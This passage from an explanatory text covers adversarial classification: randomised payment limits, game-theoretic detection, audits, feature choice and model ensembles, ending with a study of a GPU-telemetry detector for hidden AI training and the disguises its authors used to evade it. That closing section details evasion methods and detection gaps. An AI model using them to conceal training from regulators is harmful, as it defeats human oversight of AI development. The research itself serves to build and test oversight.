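The random limit also stops some honest payments that the £1,000 limit allowed. For example, the bank now stops a customer sending a builder £900 from a new phone on three days out of four. A fixed limit of £700 is a fairer comparison. If 300 honest payments are spread evenly between £400 and £1,000, the fixed limit stops 150 of them, and the random limit stops the same number on average. The thief takes £700 under the fixed limit but an average of £450 under the random one, so here randomness gives more protection for the same number of false positives. But it treats identical customers differently, which a bank may find hard to explain to them.

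Repeated attempts remove most of the benefit of a random limit. A thief who can try again on the same day starts at £1,000 and works down until a payment goes through, which brings in £700 on average. If the bank draws a new limit for every payment, the thief can keep trying £1,000 and has a 90% chance of success within eight attempts. The bank therefore needs to combine randomness with a penalty for failure, such as freezing the account after the first stopped payment.

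### How much to randomise

Vorobeychik and Li worked out the best mixture when the defender has two models and picks one at random for each record. Suppose the defender uses the first model with probability p, and the models disagree on a share Δ of records. An adversary who disguises one record to pass the first model succeeds whenever the defender uses that model. If the defender uses the second, they assume that the disguise still works unless the models disagree on it. The chance of success is

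p + (1 − p)(1 − Δ)

The adversary will attack whichever model the defender is more likely to use, so the defender does best to use each half the time. The adversary's success rate is then 1 − Δ/2. The models' accuracy on ordinary records doesn't affect this rate, because the adversary always finds a record that the model it attacks gets wrong.

Switching at random between two models gives little protection when both are accurate, because accurate models rarely disagree. If they differ on 10% of records, the attack still succeeds 95% of the time. In a test on Enron emails, Vorobeychik and Li trained two models on separate halves of the features. Switching between them made the defender's rule harder to copy, but the advantage shrank as the models learned from more data and became more alike. An adversary who finds a record that fools both models also evades any mixture of them.

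When attacks are indiscriminate, meaning that the attacker can't pick individual records and spoils a share of all of them, the defender should usually use the better model all the time instead of mixing it with a worse one. Suppose the better model misjudges 2% of records, the worse one 6%, and an attack on either spoils 30% of the records it would have judged correctly. The better model alone then misjudges 31.4% of records, while an even mixture misjudges 32.8%, because mixing adds errors without making the attack less effective. The main exception is when the better model is much easier to attack. An even mixture may then work better because it leads the attacker to target the other model.

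Both results concern only two models and treat every successful attack as equally valuable. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, let the attacker choose how much to take. The attacker keeps the reward even when caught, but then incurs a fixed penalty. This would suit a malicious phone app that earns money until the app store removes it, but not a payment that the bank stops in time. They then look for a Nash equilibrium.

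They found that the defender can limit itself to thresholds on the attacker's reward, and usually has to choose among them at random. Over most of the range, the probability of each threshold is

(rᵢ − rᵢ₋₁) / c

where rᵢ is one possible reward, rᵢ₋₁ the next smaller one and c the price of detection. The chance of getting caught then rises just fast enough to cancel the benefit of taking more.

In their numerical example, one user in five is an attacker, who gains 1 from each use of a target, up to 100 uses, and loses 120 if caught. Ordinary users use the target about 20 times. By their formulas, the defender flags nobody 36% of the time, and otherwise picks a threshold from 24 to 100, all equally likely, and flags anyone who reaches it. An attacker who uses the target 60 times is caught with probability 37/120 and gains 60 − 37 = 23 on average. One who stops at 23 uses is never caught and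 also gains 23.

The attackers copy the behaviour of roughly the busiest fifth of ordinary users. If attackers were more common at some level of use than this pattern implies, the defender would do better to always flag that level, and if they were rarer, to never flag it. The result gives a reason for the mimicry that Skillicorn described from experience, though it assumes a single encounter in which both sides know all the costs.

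### Randomness as a way to learn

*On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (Hutton, Melrod and Shao, 2026) studies randomness in rules that change as their owner learns. Suppose a lender has a set of candidate rules, one of which would make no mistakes even after people alter their records in response to it. In a few randomly chosen rounds, the lender announces that it will accept the next applicant. That person has no reason to alter anything, so the lender sees a true record and can discard every rule that would have misjudged them. In the other rounds, the lender uses a rule drawn at random from those that remain.

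The expected number of mistakes over T rounds grows as √(T log n). With n = 1,000 rules and T = 10,000 rounds, that is about 260, up to a constant factor, and the lender accepts everybody in fewer than 3% of rounds. Trying the rules one at a time until each fails could lead to nearly 1,000 mistakes.

The advantage disappears over long runs. Let k be the largest number of other records that any record can turn into, and let d be the Littlestone dimension, the counterpart of the VC dimension for records that arrive one at a time. After about dk² rounds, no method, randomized or not, can guarantee fewer than about dk mistakes. If d is 5 and k is 20, the limit is about 100 mistakes after about 2,000 rounds.

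Hutton and colleagues have the lender show each person the rule it has drawn, because earlier work found this strictly better than hiding the draw. If people see only the probabilities, the lender's mistakes can keep growing in proportion to the number of rounds. With the daily limit, however, announcing the draw would raise the thief's takings from £450 to £700. The results differ because Hutton and colleagues count wrong verdicts in the worst case, and people in their model change their records for free and lose nothing if they fail. The thief has one stolen account and loses the only chance to use it if the payment fails.

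### Checking some of the records

A lender can also ask for proof. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, analyse a lender that chooses both a scoring rule and an audit policy, which sets how often it detects a false claim about each feature and what happens to people it catches. In their basic model, a person stops faking a feature when

p × L ≥ G

Here p is the chance of detection, and L is what the person loses if caught, which is the missed loan plus any penalty. G is how much more the person would gain from faking than from their best honest option if nobody checked.

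In their example, a loan is worth 1 to an applicant. An applicant caught lying loses the loan and pays a penalty of 1, so L is 2. Earning a credential that qualifies for the loan costs 0.6, and overstating savings costs 0.2, so G, the difference, is 0.4. If the lender detects 5% of false claims, lying costs 0.2 plus an expected loss of 0.1, and the applicant lies. At 40%, lying costs 1.0, and the applicant earns the credential. A detection rate of 20% would have been enough to make lying cost as much as the credential.

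Without audits, a lender has to give little weight to a feature that people can easily fake, even if it predicts well, but audits can make the feature usable again. In the two-feature bank, a fraudster spends 1 to fill in the reference field and gains 10, so G is 9. If a fraudster who was caught lost 30 (L), the bank could stop this by detecting 30% of false references, and rule A would go back to 50 errors, compared with 200 for rule B. Audits work best on people the auditor can find afterwards. A thief using a stolen account may lose only the payment, in which case L is 10 and the bank would have to detect 90% of false references.

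Auditing more than is needed to deter faking can reduce accuracy, because checks sometimes accuse honest people. Suppose an audit policy wrongly flags honest applicants at one-twentieth the rate that it catches liars. In the example, raising the detection rate from 20% to 60% deters no more liars, but it increases the share of honest applicants flagged from 1% to 3%. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that accuracy is then highest at the lowest detection rate that stops the faking, as long as deterrence is worth having at all.

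Very different policies can also satisfy the condition. With G at 0.4, detecting 20% of false claims and imposing a loss of 2 deters as well as detecting 4% and imposing a loss of 10. A company that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations will prefer rare checks and severe penalties, because checks cost money. Someone who counts the harm to wrongly accused applicants would choose more checks and milder penalties.

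Limited inspections are hard to allocate when people can fake several features. Checking savings does not deter a loan applicant who can lie about income instead, so the lender has to guard against every profitable lie at once. With many features and a fixed number of inspections, finding the best allocation is NP-hard. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's analysis assumes that applicants know the audit policy and that a large lie is no easier to detect than a small one, and they tested it only in simulations.

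### Judging features by how they end up

An audit makes a feature harder to fake. A bank can also choose features by how well they will work after fraudsters adapt to them. In *Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries* (2010), Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton modelled an adversary who changes bad records and a defender who then refits, and compared features at the point where neither side gains from further changes. In their simplest simulation, half the records are bad, and each bad record that passes unaltered is worth 1 to the adversary. The initial errors below follow from the distributions they chose.

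| Feature | Distance between good and bad averages | Cost of changing it by one unit | Error at first | Error after the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.45 | 11% | 13% |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 7% | 23% |

The feature that best separates the groups at first ends up separating them worst. The hardest feature to change doesn't end up best either, because it was too weak a predictor to begin with.

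A second simulation used five features, with 30% of the records bad. The fifth feature had the highest cost per unit, and a predictor using it alone had an error of only 4.8% at first. After the adversary responded, the error was 30%, no better than flagging nothing. The bad records had similar values of this feature, so a modest change moved most of them into the normal range and left the adversary with 82% of the original profit. How well a feature resists faking therefore depends on the total cost of reaching a normal value compared with the gain, which can't be judged from the cost per unit alone.

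The ranking of feature pairs changed in the same way. Error rose from 2.0% to 23.4% for the pair that started with the lowest error, and from 7.7% to 12.5% for the pair that ended with the lowest. With all five features, the error after the adversary's response was 6.1%. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues approximated these end points one feature at a time because computing them exactly would have taken too long.

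Dropping features can also help an adversary who can replace one feature with another, as Li and Vorobeychik showed in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* (2014). Engineers often prune features that add little to accuracy on past records, which makes a model faster and less likely to fit chance patterns. Suppose a spam filter gives 2.0 points for "cheap" and 1.8 for "inexpensive". Replacing the first word with the second lowers a message's score by only 0.2. If an engineer prunes "inexpensive" because it is rare in past spam, the same replacement lowers the score by 2.0. The engineer could instead merge the two words into one feature, so that swapping them doesn't change the score.

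### Using several models together

A defender with two models can run both on every record instead of choosing one at random. If the bank stops a payment whenever either model flags it, a disguise aimed at one model has to get past the other as well. If the models disagree on 10% of records, then under the same assumptions as before, the attack succeeds 90% of the time, compared with 95% when the bank picks each model half the time. The drawback is more false positives, since the bank now stops every honest payment that either model flags.

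However, someone who knows both models can treat the combination as a single fixed detector and search for a record that passes it. Combining models helps most when they rely on different evidence, so that a change that gets a record past one doesn't also get it past the other. Even ten models will tend to fail together if they all use the same easily faked features.

### Detecting hidden AI training

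Some proposals for governing AI would restrict or register large training runs but leave companies free to use finished models. To enforce such a rule, a regulator has to know which chips are training a model, and their owner may want to hide that training. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) built a detector for this purpose in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* and attacked it themselves over five rounds.

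Their detector reads nine measurements from each graphics processor (GPU) once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. It has no access to the model or its data. It combines 400 decision trees, which they trained on 1,404 runs of training, ordinary model use and unrelated work such as video processing. The runs covered nine types of GPU, and 421 of the runs were disguised training.

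They chose these measurements because training a model takes more energy than running it. A finished model processing text only computes an output. Training also works backwards through the model to adjust its parameters, and this step takes about twice as much computation as producing the output. Training therefore needs roughly three times the energy for the same amount of text. Somebody hiding it can spread the work out or mix it with other tasks, but can't train the model without the backward step.

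This does more to limit how much training an evader can hide than to stop them hiding any. A regulator doesn't know how much text a chip has processed, and a chip busy with permitted work also draws a lot of power. Rahman and Tajdari compared tasks by computation per unit of data moved, and 101 of 286 set-ups that weren't training fell within the range for training. They therefore relied on patterns over time, such as how power and memory rise and fall together. In the version they propose for use, the step that separates training from ordinary model use ignores absolute levels of power and memory because an evader could imitate them.

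In each round, the researchers invented new disguises, tested the existing detector on them and then retrained it. The table shows the share of disguised training that each detector caught, from the hardest disguise in the round to the easiest. For the last column, they retrained the detector on disguises other than the one under test.

| Round and type of disguise | Detector trained without disguises | Previous round's detector | Retrained, disguise left out |
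|---|---|---|---|
| 1: varying the chip's workload | 6–96% | – | 59–100% |
| 2: using less memory, imitating other work | 0–91% | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3: mixing training with ordinary model use | 52–60% | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4: combined methods on one chip | 19–100% | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4: spreading training over several chips | 72–100% | 71–100% | 100% |
| 5: designed with full knowledge of the detector | – | 6–100% | 43–87% |

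The detector always caught disguises it had trained on. Its average detection rate on disguises left out of training was 95.2% when the evader had no inside knowledge, and 92.2% with the fifth round included.

The last column probably overstates how well the detector would handle a new attack, because the same two researchers invented all the disguises and the detector had trained on ones similar to the one left out. The previous round's detector did not have this advantage, so its results are a better guide to how a detector would perform when a new method first appears. In the third round, that detector caught only about half of the disguised training.

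Secrecy clearly mattered in the fifth round. Evaders who knew how the detector worked and could consult a copy of it while training escaped it up to 94% of the time. Retraining the detector on some of their methods raised detection of the others to between 43% and 87%. But nobody then tested the retrained detector against evaders who had full knowledge of it and could adapt to it. Rahman and Tajdari call for more such rounds to find out whether resistance keeps improving or an evader with inside knowledge can always escape detection.

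The results are most encouraging for training spread over several chips, which the detector caught at least 99.6% of the time, even when its training data did not include the disguise. Large models need many chips, and the traffic between them is hard to hide. But the tests used at most eight chips, while leading developers use many thousands. The detector also wrongly flagged about 3% of 30-second samples from permitted work, so a regulator watching thousands of chips would need to see a pattern of flags before acting.

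All of this assumes that the measurements are genuine. A company that controls its own machines could report false readings, so the regulator would need tamper-resistant hardware to take and sign the measurements. A separate meter can partly check them. Rahman and Tajdari measured a desktop computer's power at the wall socket and subtracted the power its graphics processor reported. The difference was 68 to 80 watts for ordinary work and 180 to 230 watts for several of the disguises, which changed the graphics processor's readings but also kept the computer's main processor busy.
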